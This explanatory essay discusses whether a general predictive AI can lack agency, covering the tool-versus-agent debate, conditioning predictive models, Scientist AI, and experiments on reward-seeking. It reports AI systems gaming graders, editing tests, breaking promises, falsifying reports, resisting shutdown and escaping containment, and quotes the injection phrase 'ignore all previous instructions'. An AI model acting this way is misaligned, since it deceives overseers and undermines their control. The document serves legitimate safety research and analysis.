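# General predictive AI without agency: whether it can be built, and why developers might run it as an agent anyway

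## Predictors, tools and agents

A general predictive AI would estimate the probability of almost any statement about the world. Someone might ask it how likely a drug is to pass its trials, or a river to flood in March, and get back a number. The system would do nothing else, such as send messages, buy things or run code. Some researchers see this as a safer route to very capable AI than building agents, which is the route the leading companies have taken. Agents choose actions for their expected effect on a goal and keep acting over many steps.

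The idea's value depends on whether developers can train such a broad predictor to have no goals and not steer events. It also depends on whether they would keep using it only for prediction once they could earn or achieve more by connecting it to tools and letting it act.

A *predictor* here means a model that outputs probabilities or forecasts and takes no other action. It is general if people can ask it about almost any subject, and narrow if it handles only one, such as the weather or the shapes of proteins. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can take any form, so a predictor is a very restricted oracle. A *tool AI* works out options and displays them, but leaves people to act. Writers on the subject often use these terms interchangeably, which causes some of their disagreements.

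### Prediction and reinforcement learning

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This initial training consists only of repeating these steps over trillions of tokens.

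A human forecaster can work under the same rule. If she gives an event the probability $p$, her penalty is $-\ln p$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it does not. This rule rewards honesty because her average penalty is lowest when she reports the true frequency. If it rains on 70% of days like today, a forecast of 0.7 gives her an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.63 for a forecast of 0.6.

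In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model takes an action, the situation changes, the model receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Training pushes the model towards the behaviour that brings the largest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below one, gives later rewards less weight. The standard example is a program that learns chess by playing games and getting a point for each win.

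Reinforcement learning rewards a model for changing its situation, while training it to predict fixed data does not. A chess move, for example, changes the board, and the reward depends on the board. The next word of an old newspaper article is the same whatever the model guesses, so the model can lower its penalty only by guessing better. Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, starting with prediction.

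### What makes a system an agent

There is no agreed definition of agency. The one that fits this subject best appears on LawZero's *Research* page. LawZero is a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, and it is trying to build a general predictor under the name Scientist AI. It rests agency on three components, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions that a system is able to take in the world. A model that can only print a number has very few. A model with a bank account and an internet connection has a great many.
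- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program that plays to win has it.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that loss of control requires an AI system to have intelligence, goals and affordances, which are ways to act on the world. A thermostat has a goal and one way to act but almost no intelligence, while a weather model has a good deal of intelligence about air masses but no goal or way to act. Bengio and colleagues plan to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and minimize the affordances.

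Other scholars divide agency into different components. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) leaves out intelligence and measures how rigid a system's preferences are, how long it can proceed without human oversight, and how far it persists with a goal when it meets obstacles. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) surveys a longer list of proposals, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. LawZero's version is useful for deciding what to build because it names parts a designer could try to remove.

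The word "agent" also applies at different levels, and people who argue about it often have different levels in mind. The first is the trained model, a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities. The second is the system around the model, ordinary code that may call the model once and print the result, or call it a thousand times, carry out its outputs and feed back the results. The third is how people use the whole system. A firm that does whatever its forecasting software recommends has, in a sense, made an agent out of the software and the staff.

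When *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* was announced on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed about what makes an AI an agent. One held that an AI is an agent if people mean to act on its advice in any way. Another replied that it depends on how the AI was trained, not on how it is used. A third thought that training and the surrounding code both contribute, and someone suggested that a model might not be an agent by itself, while the model together with a way of using it is one. These positions conflict much less once each commenter specifies whether they mean the model or the whole system. A safety claim about a predictor may be true of the model without being true of the system.

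### Google Maps as a model for AI

The argument goes back to May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. The Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small organisation that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. One of his objections was that it took for granted that such an AI would be an agent.

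Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then presents that calculation to the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that as long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose the tool's second step, which is safer, and that nearly all existing software let them do so. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", AGI being artificial general intelligence, an AI with at least human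 ability across all domains.

Karnofsky had worked the idea out a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, begin with a call and go on for weeks by email. Partway through, Karnofsky writes his tool down as a short program. In outline:

```
for each action in the list:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
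    score = utility(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far: keep this action
report(best action)
```

The utility function comes from what the user typed in, and the data and the list of actions are fixed beforehand. Only `predict` has to do something that people and computers could not do in 2011. Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn named `predict`.

Tallinn had already argued, as his main reason, that such a system is unstable because anyone can connect a trivial "master" program to it. The master program repeatedly queries the predictor for the data packets that would best serve some measurable goal, and sends them. His example of a goal was lowering the oxygen content of the atmosphere. In the program above, this means replacing `report` with `execute` and running the whole program in a loop. When Tallinn asked whether he agreed that this was a rather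 trivial extension, Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely", and said that a program that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded human being.

Tallinn also argued that competition would put groups running rival systems under strong pressure to cut the time each system spent waiting for human instructions. Karnofsky accepted that this pressure would exist but doubted that it mattered. He thought a greedy owner would ask the tool for superweapons and use them, and would be the least likely person to let it act unsupervised.

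Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed less about the danger than this may suggest. Karnofsky agreed that his tool would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger came from its user, whom it would help get whatever they wanted. Tallinn was worried about how easily the tool could be run without a human user.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder, answered Karnofsky later in 2012 with a four-part reply. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) summarizes the reply as claiming that building a tool AI is not trivial, and that it is not obvious that people should or will build general AI that way.

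Yudkowsky began by arguing that a planning tool and an agent are much more alike internally than they appear from the outside. Both need a predictive model of the world and some way to identify the user within it. The people who could make an agent safe are therefore mostly the same people one would want working on the tool.

Producing a plan is also harder than the phrase "just show me the plan" suggests. Karnofsky's program loops over every possible action, which no real planner can do. Even route-finding programs rely on shortcuts that skip most routes. For harder problems, the shortcuts themselves have to be discovered. Yudkowsky noted that mathematicians took some thirty years to establish that twenty moves always suffice for a Rubik's Cube, and that they needed new research and purpose-written code to do it. A planner that outdid them would have to be capable of the same sort of work.

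The `report` step is no easier, though it looks simple. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions, and perhaps no human could check an explanation of why a certain DNA sequence will yield a cure. If the designer then requires that users understand the plan, or end up satisfied with it, the program is choosing its words for their effect on people. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter on his post, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which ends the disease at no cost.

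Yudkowsky also argued that the Institute's silence about tool AI was not negligent, since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other founders of the field had not seen it as the obvious solution. He added that most software acts without consulting people. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. The programs that do consult people are the ones people notice. He concluded that comparing AI designs is work for full-time specialists.

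The examples of software that acts without asking are the strongest part of this argument, because they show what engineers do when getting human approval is not worth the trouble. The arguments about planning and explaining are good ones against Karnofsky's tool, but they apply less to a strict predictor, which returns only a probability and does not search for a plan or write a summary. It leaves that work to people, who must think of the actions to ask about, so it is less useful.

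Stuart Armstrong also questioned the summary in *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012). He observed that the best plan for a grand aim would probably read like a long string of technical commands, so people would mostly be judging the description of the plan rather than the plan itself. He also worried that if users can abandon a plan halfway, plans they would want to abandon will score badly, and the highest-scoring plans will be ones nobody wants to stop until it is too late. One commenter objected that a tool only reports which plans would score highest and does not try to get them adopted. This objection holds if the score measures only what would happen if people carried the plan out, but not if it also counts the chance that they will. Karnofsky's program does not specify which.

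### The trouble with oracles

Armstrong thought it more sensible to work on an oracle than a tool. Karnofsky had carefully distinguished the two because the oracles he had read about were agents that had goals and that people hoped to contain. Yudkowsky argued that oracles must have goals. His argument, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is that an AI that only answers questions still "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to learn and pick good answers out of a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software solves hard search problems without anything one would call a motive.

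The usual categories come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: oracles answer questions, genies carry out a wish, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to act. Tallinn quoted them to Karnofsky from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) before it was finished. In the finished book, Bostrom warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would give immense power to whoever controls it. He also thought that a search strong enough to answer very hard questions might have to plan its own work and look for more computing power, and that the machine running it would then begin to resemble an agent. This is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's point, since it treats goals as a possible by-product of hard search rather than a precondition of all thinking.

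Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, best known for its economic argument that agents will win out, lists further ways for an oracle to go wrong. The oracle's answers might lead users to ask easier questions, or it might bring about changes that make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Both would happen only if the oracle's answers were geared toward improving its accuracy on later questions. Neither would help a system that training has shaped only to match each answer to a fixed record. The hard part of deciding whether predictive AI can be built without agency is knowing whether real training can produce such a system.

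### The chess classifier

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between agents and non-agents by comparing a chess program with a classifier trained by the penalty rule described earlier. The chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while the classifier is not goal-directed.

A commenter on LessWrong replied that the distinction disappears on inspection. One could easily train a model to sort chess moves by quality, and the same model could be called a classifier or a chess player depending on whether its outputs are labeled "classifications" or "moves". The commenter added that a language model, too, is "merely" predicting the next token from one point of view, so the fact that a system can be described in harmless terms is little evidence of how safe it is.

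The best answer, from the same thread, is that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs have been selected to bring about certain outcomes, even against resistance. An agent's outputs therefore have to change if people plan to respond differently. An oracle's outputs are selected to meet some other standard, such as truth, which does not depend on what anyone does next.

Chess can also illustrate the difference between training a network to predict and training it on the results of its outputs. Suppose a network learns from positions that experts have graded, and its penalty depends only on how closely its grades match theirs. Its owner may print the grades, play the top move or play the worst one. This choice doesn't affect the grades, because nothing that happens afterwards enters the training. Now suppose the network instead learns by playing games and earning points for wins,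 but someone swaps its best moves for its worst before they reach the board. Given enough games, training will reverse the network's outputs to compensate. Without the swapping, the two networks might recommend identical moves, even though only the second was trained on the results of its moves.

The same commenter placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end, a system takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's stock price. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is many steps away from that end, with shorter tasks and less direct contact with the outside world. At the far end, the training signal depends directly on the output and not at all on what the output causes. A competent system trained at the stock-price end is almost certain to be a powerful agent, while one trained at the far end is much less likely to be.

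That answer supports the distinction for models better than for systems. Its author granted that surrounding code could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long reinforcement learning does. Supervised training could also copy an agent's behaviour into a model that never acted, just as grades from an expert player reflect the expert's wish to win. The original critic remained uneasy about how little effort it takes to turn an oracle into an agent. If a user asks the oracle what code to put into a robot and then runs that code, the oracle's output is moving physical objects. This critic wrote that people can choose to make agents, but that it is less clear they can easily choose not to. Another commenter suggested that if training without outcomes needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, the additional computing power might reintroduce some agency.

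### How the forecast looked in 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, West asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side had been right. JP Addison thought both had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become far more general than the believers in tools expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic". This surprised him because he would have expected such general ability to require agency. He recalled that evaluators had needed to coax GPT-4 into doing things that a system with even rudimentary agency would have done on its own. Oliver Habryka disagreed, arguing that the models were predicting humans, who are agents, and that Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to talk users out of having it shut down.

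Daniel Kokotajlo concluded from the trend in AI development that the default path led to agents unless people coordinated to avoid it. He said he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete after five more years, with no coordinated slowdown to explain it. On LessWrong, where the question was also posted as *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one reader credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the generative AI boom so early, but thought Branwen was ultimately winning the argument because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

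Kokotajlo's prediction came true in less than five years. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then two months later called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". By October 2026, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) was proposing to reorganise parts of computer science around systems that pursue goals.

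## How text predictors acquire goals during training

Today's general predictors are language models, and training gives them some goals. A model can learn goal-directed behaviour by copying people who have goals, and can learn more when developers reward it for results. Training might also produce an optimiser inside the network with an aim nobody rewarded, though the evidence for that is much weaker.

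### Goals copied from text

People usually write because they want something. A seller writes an email to make a sale, and the record of a chess game shows two players trying to win. A model that predicts how the email continues has to represent what the seller wants and how sellers try to get it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), written after a run of incidents in which AI agents had cheated on tasks, escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, traces part of this behaviour to imitation. A model that copies patterns from human writing also picks up the writers' goals, and self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in that writing.

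A system can represent a goal without having it, just as a historian can work out what Napoleon would do next without sharing his wish to invade Russia. In a language model this difference can easily disappear, because the same output is both a prediction of the next word and the next word of a new text. If the prompt is the first half of a blackmail letter, accurately predicting the rest produces a complete letter that someone could send.

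In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could use such a predictor safely. They compare its training data to a camera's output. Just as a camera turns a scene into a picture, data collection turns the world into a set of documents. People write down some of what they do, and software gathers and filters the writing. A good predictor of the documents needs some model of both the world and how the documents were collected. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a large model could predict well by only simulating one author at a time, since what people write depends on what is happening around them.

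On this view, prompting is *conditioning*. The user supplies some text, and the model returns what would probably follow in a world where that text existed. Users can condition only on observations. They can supply a news report that a drug works, but not the fact that it works, and the model may assign a higher probability to the report being mistaken or dishonest than to it being true.

The predictor that Hubinger and colleagues describe is also *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction available and never picks an early word to make later words easier to predict. It would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its accuracy, but it might write out a plan for doing so if it were predicting an agent that would make one.

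### Predicting the work of a dangerous AI

Researchers might want a text that no human has yet written, such as a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. They could write the opening of such a paper, date it next year and let the model continue. The best continuation depends on who probably wrote the opening. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the most likely players were human grandmasters, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI improves, a model asked for outstanding work becomes more likely to predict what an AI would write, and that AI might want to manipulate its readers.

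Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that a hostile, superhuman AI exists and can plant documents, and let $E$ be the text in the prompt. Then

$$P(A\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(E\mid A)\,P(A)+P(E\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns $A$ a prior probability of 0.001, and that $P(E\mid A)=1$ because such an AI could make any document appear. If the prompt is the start of an ordinary research paper that had a 50% chance of appearing anyway, the probability of $A$ rises only to 0.2%. If it is the start of a full solution that humans had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding in time, the probability of $A$ rises to 91%, and the continuation is mostly a guess at what a hostile AI would write. The probability of $A$ reaches 50% when the chance of humans producing the document is about 0.001, the same as the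 prior probability of $A$.

The 91% estimate relies heavily on setting $P(E\mid A)$ to 1. Hubinger and colleagues argue for this value because an AI that knew which prompts people would use could arrange for the world to match them. If the chance that it would plant this particular paper were only 1%, the estimate would fall to 9%. That is still too high for comfort when the text is meant to guide the design of powerful AI, but the drop shows how much the result depends on the motives assumed for an AI that may not exist.

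This matters even if the model is not superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should take advice from a human researcher who was trying to write what a malign superintelligence would write. The training data does not have to contain such an AI's work either, since a model that understands the idea can assign some probability to such an AI being the author.

Hubinger and colleagues have only slight evidence that models make this kind of inference. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote a bland essay on the future of AI. When they added "This article was written by" at the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words at the top, it named "Sophia". They note that this version had gone through further training, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI. The example shows a model attributing text to an AI, but the essay was harmless.

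One proposed remedy is a prompt that makes other AIs less likely. The prompt might describe a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to carry on for decades. If the model gives the war a 1% chance and the survivors a 10% chance of success, the probability of the human explanation rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the probability of $A$ falls from 91% to 50%. No story about the future can remove the 0.001 prior probability of $A$, because an AI that already exists could also fake the reports of the war. Training only on old documents would lower that prior, but discarding the newer data would make the model less useful.

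Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that having a model predict the future is safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in that future, so without a remedy the method helps only where things were already going well. They still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of language models.

A predictor that returns only a probability is less exposed to this problem, because nobody asks it to continue the hostile AI's paper. But a model trained on text learns what people are likely to write, which is not always true. It may also fail to treat a question about next year as a question about the future. Hubinger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. They thought developers could probably correct this by training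 on documents in date order or by labelling each with its date and source.

### Training on results

Reinforcement learning gives a model goals more directly. Bengio describes three ways companies use it. They reward chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, agents that complete tasks with software tools, and behaviour that human raters approve of, often using another AI to predict the raters' scores. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio adds that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism, much as people speak of a plant seeking sunlight.

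Training on approval is a particular problem for a predictor because it can increase flattery at the expense of accuracy. Raters often score text that tells them what they want to hear higher than text that is true. Bengio also argues that staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a model trained to achieve goals may come to act as if it had these goals too.

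How much agency training produces probably depends on what earns the reward. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* placed training methods on a spectrum and named four things that make a dangerous agent more likely: a training signal based on outcomes, a long wait before the outcome, a tight feedback loop between system and world, and a large part of the world between the model and the result. These tend to increase together, as some examples show.

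| Training task | What determines the score | Typical wait | What lies between output and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word of a fixed text | The recorded word | None | Nothing |
| Solve a maths problem | The final answer | Minutes | The model's own reasoning |
| Repair a program | Whether the tests pass | Hours | Files, tools and the tests themselves |
| Run a company | The stock price | Years | Staff, customers, rivals and investors |

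Tasks further down the table give a model more ways to raise its score without doing the intended job. A model predicting a fixed text can raise its score only by predicting better. On a programming task it may be able to edit the tests, and a system running a company could mislead investors. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so the later tasks create more chances for training to strengthen planning, deception and the pursuit of resources.

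The critic in the same discussion accepted that this is a spectrum and that moving towards fixed data helps, but doubted that a model at the fixed-data end would stay harmless. One reason was that any system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how agents achieve their goals. Engineers already use this in decision transformers, which learn from recorded games or robot movements, each labelled with the score it earned. Given a high score as the label, the model produces the moves that would probably go with that score, and so plays well without having played any games in training. The critic also suggested that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might draw an analogy between them and itself and begin to deceive.

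The defender conceded that training on fixed data could produce an agent by accident, because nobody understands training well enough to rule it out, but saw no reason to think this was equally likely at every point on the spectrum. That seems right. The objection about computing power is harder to answer, because nobody in the discussion knew whether the extra computation would restore as much agency as the safer training signal had removed.

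Developers have meanwhile come to rely much less on fixed data. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reports that reinforcement learning now uses, on balance, more computing power than pretraining, and that it runs across about a million training environments. Developers pretrained one model, Beam, on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

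### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Developers hope that a model trained this way learns to do what its users want. It might instead learn to produce whatever the *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, will score highly. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want, so developers cannot tell which kind they have by watching it in normal use.

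In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and the safety laboratory Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They changed what a model had learned about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too.

The method starts with fictional memos, news stories and style guides, about 4,600 for each claim. One set claims that OpenAI's grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the Python language, the list comprehension. Another claims that users prefer the longer way, an explicit loop. The researchers trained one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what graders and users like, never how AI models respond. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If $R$ is the share of solutions with list comprehensions,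 the measure is

$$R(\text{grader likes them, users do not}) - R(\text{users like them, grader does not}).$$

A positive result means the model followed the grader. The researchers used log-odds instead of percentages for most comparisons, so that changes in rates already close to 0% or 100% would still be visible.

The documents must give the parties opposing preferences. In an earlier version, they described only one party's taste. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured list comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and started using them. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that as a test.

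Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version rather than to the method, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

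The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. None had received safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, the grader influenced later checkpoints more than earlier ones, while the checkpoints' choice between users, leadership and European law changed much less. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

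Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty |
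|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents made about a twofold difference in the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and a nearly seventyfold difference at the late one. They did not teach the late checkpoint to lie, since it broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of them. The striking result is that it did so only 9% of the time once it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

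Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred list style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the cheating models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

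Some of the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning also suggests this. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model answered with an even number. OpenAI had found that explicit reasoning about graders increased over the same training run. Written reasoning may not reveal every case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

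The evidence that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in the o3 run is good, but it comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo may be different, but Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to get their documents to work and had warned that a negative result on a new model might only mean the documents had failed.

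Reward-seeking is a problem in a predictor even if the model never uses tools. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader might give confident forecasts because graders score confidence highly. Its probabilities would then partly reflect how the grader scores answers, and a test scored by a similar grader might not reveal this.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model can earn high rewards without representing reward at all. In the extreme case it could memorise a good action for every situation in training. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when reasoning about reward would win out over such local skills. Its dynamics resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

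$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(s_R-s_L),$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about reward, and $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the average scores with and without that reasoning. The post adds that both kinds of skill improve with use, and that learning in one environment partly carries over to others.

During training, an AI can practice a trick for one programming task only on similar tasks, but it can practice working out what the grader checks on almost any task. In the post's simulations, a sufficiently varied set of environments therefore makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out rare. This holds only if reasoning about reward improves scores on average and transfers to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. One reader objected that the simulations include no penalty for learning an additional skill, and another thought that narrower motives might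 be easier to learn. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and calls for experiments.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such arguments. It introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks the framework on real reinforcement learning runs. If varied training does favour reward-seeking, as *Physics of RL* suggests, the million environments Lambert describes are a reason to expect more of it.

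A habit the model copied from human text could get a head start when reinforcement learning begins, because traits that are already common may spread faster. In the replicator equation, a trait present in half of all attempts spreads about 25 times as fast as one present in 1% of them, given the same difference in scores. Geodesic, a research group that studies models' traits before reinforcement learning, describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in its own toy model.

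### Optimisers that nobody rewarded

The remaining possibility is that training on fixed text produces a goal by itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out the general argument. Training checks a network's outputs, not how the network arrives at them. Some predictions are easiest to make by searching through possibilities. For example, looking for good chess moves helps to predict a grandmaster's next move. Training may therefore build a search procedure into the network, and a search procedure needs some standard for ranking what it finds. If that standard favored accurate predictions on the training data but not elsewhere, the network could pursue a goal its developers never chose.

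The weak step in the argument is from searching to having an aim in the world. A network can search for a grandmaster's best move in order to predict it, without aiming to affect anything. Training on fixed text gives no advantage to a network that tries to influence what comes next, but it also doesn't penalise a hidden aim as long as the predictions stay good. Whether a predictor acquires such an aim therefore depends on which kinds of network training tends to produce. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that prediction is a simple objective, and that a network is more likely to adopt a simple objective than a complicated one. They also listed what a language model might be internally, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent seeking power, but did not claim to know which was correct.

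Familiar training failures give the argument only partial support. Højmark and colleagues describe a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The game program learned the wrong goal, but it was trained on rewards. The classifier was trained on fixed data, and it learned a wrong rule without acquiring any tendency to send patients to a particular hospital. A hidden optimiser in a pure predictor would need both the wrong standard and the ability to plan how to meet it.

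The cleanest test would use a capable model trained only to predict ordinary text, but such models may be disappearing. Lambert notes that developers now add examples of worked-out reasoning to the training data before reinforcement learning starts, and that it is unclear whether a "true base model" still exists, in public or inside the laboratories. If researchers found planning in a recent model trained without reinforcement learning, they would still have to determine whether it arose by itself or came from those examples.

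## Training a general predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Scientist AI, LawZero's project, is the most detailed plan for building a general predictor without these sources of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* described it in 2025 without equations. A *world model* would generate theories to explain the available data, and an *inference machine* would use those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned the plan into formal requirements and a theorem about safety. They call a predictor "disinterested" if its training gives it no stake in what its answers bring about.

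Current language models learn to continue human text and are rewarded for results. The plan replaces both kinds of training.

### Facts and claims

In raw text, a true sentence looks the same as a false one. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose rewriting the data before training, a step they call *contextualization*. Each item becomes one of two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records what a source said, where, and when. Ordinary text counts as a communication act by default.

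For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record that the society said this, which is true even if the claim itself is false. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a *latent variable*, which nobody has directly observed and whose probability the predictor must infer from the rest of the data. A greeting is neither true nor false, so the dataset would record that a certain person said "Hello!"

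In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine the internet filling up with pages that say the Earth is flat. Each page would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the claim, whereas a predictor trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people making it.

As a made-up example, suppose the predictor gives a new drug a 20% chance of working. The manufacturer would announce success with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it does not, so the announcement raises the estimate only to 27%. A thousand reprints add almost nothing, because they would appear whether or not the drug works. An independent laboratory would report a positive result with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.05 if it does not, so its positive report raises the estimate from 27% to 86%.

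Contextualization might also protect the predictor from commands that attackers hide in text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "ignore all previous instructions". The system would record that somebody wrote those words, and it isn't trained to follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues expect this protection to be partial, since an attacker might corrupt the contextualization software itself.

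Someone still has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, and Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun". Yet they also want to record scientific theories as communication acts, so that the predictor can weigh the current consensus against its rivals. Few people would dispute these two examples, but many claims in medicine and economics are neither this settled nor openly controversial. If one of those claims were wrongly classed as a fact, it would enter the data as an established truth. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting but no finished algorithm. They expect occasional errors and propose handling them with data checks and more cautious answers.

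In response to a philosophical objection, Bengio and colleagues argue that the method doesn't have to take sides on whether moral claims can be true or false, because it only has to record who made the claim. Philosophers who disagree about whether "torture is wrong" is a fact can still agree that a particular person said it. However, the predictor isn't guaranteed to find moral truths, if there are any.

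Contextualization does not remove the ability to imitate. Bengio and colleagues argue that an accurate predictor would keep all the information needed to continue a text, because someone could ask it for the probability of each next word, but that continuing a text is never its training task.

### One correct answer to each question

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

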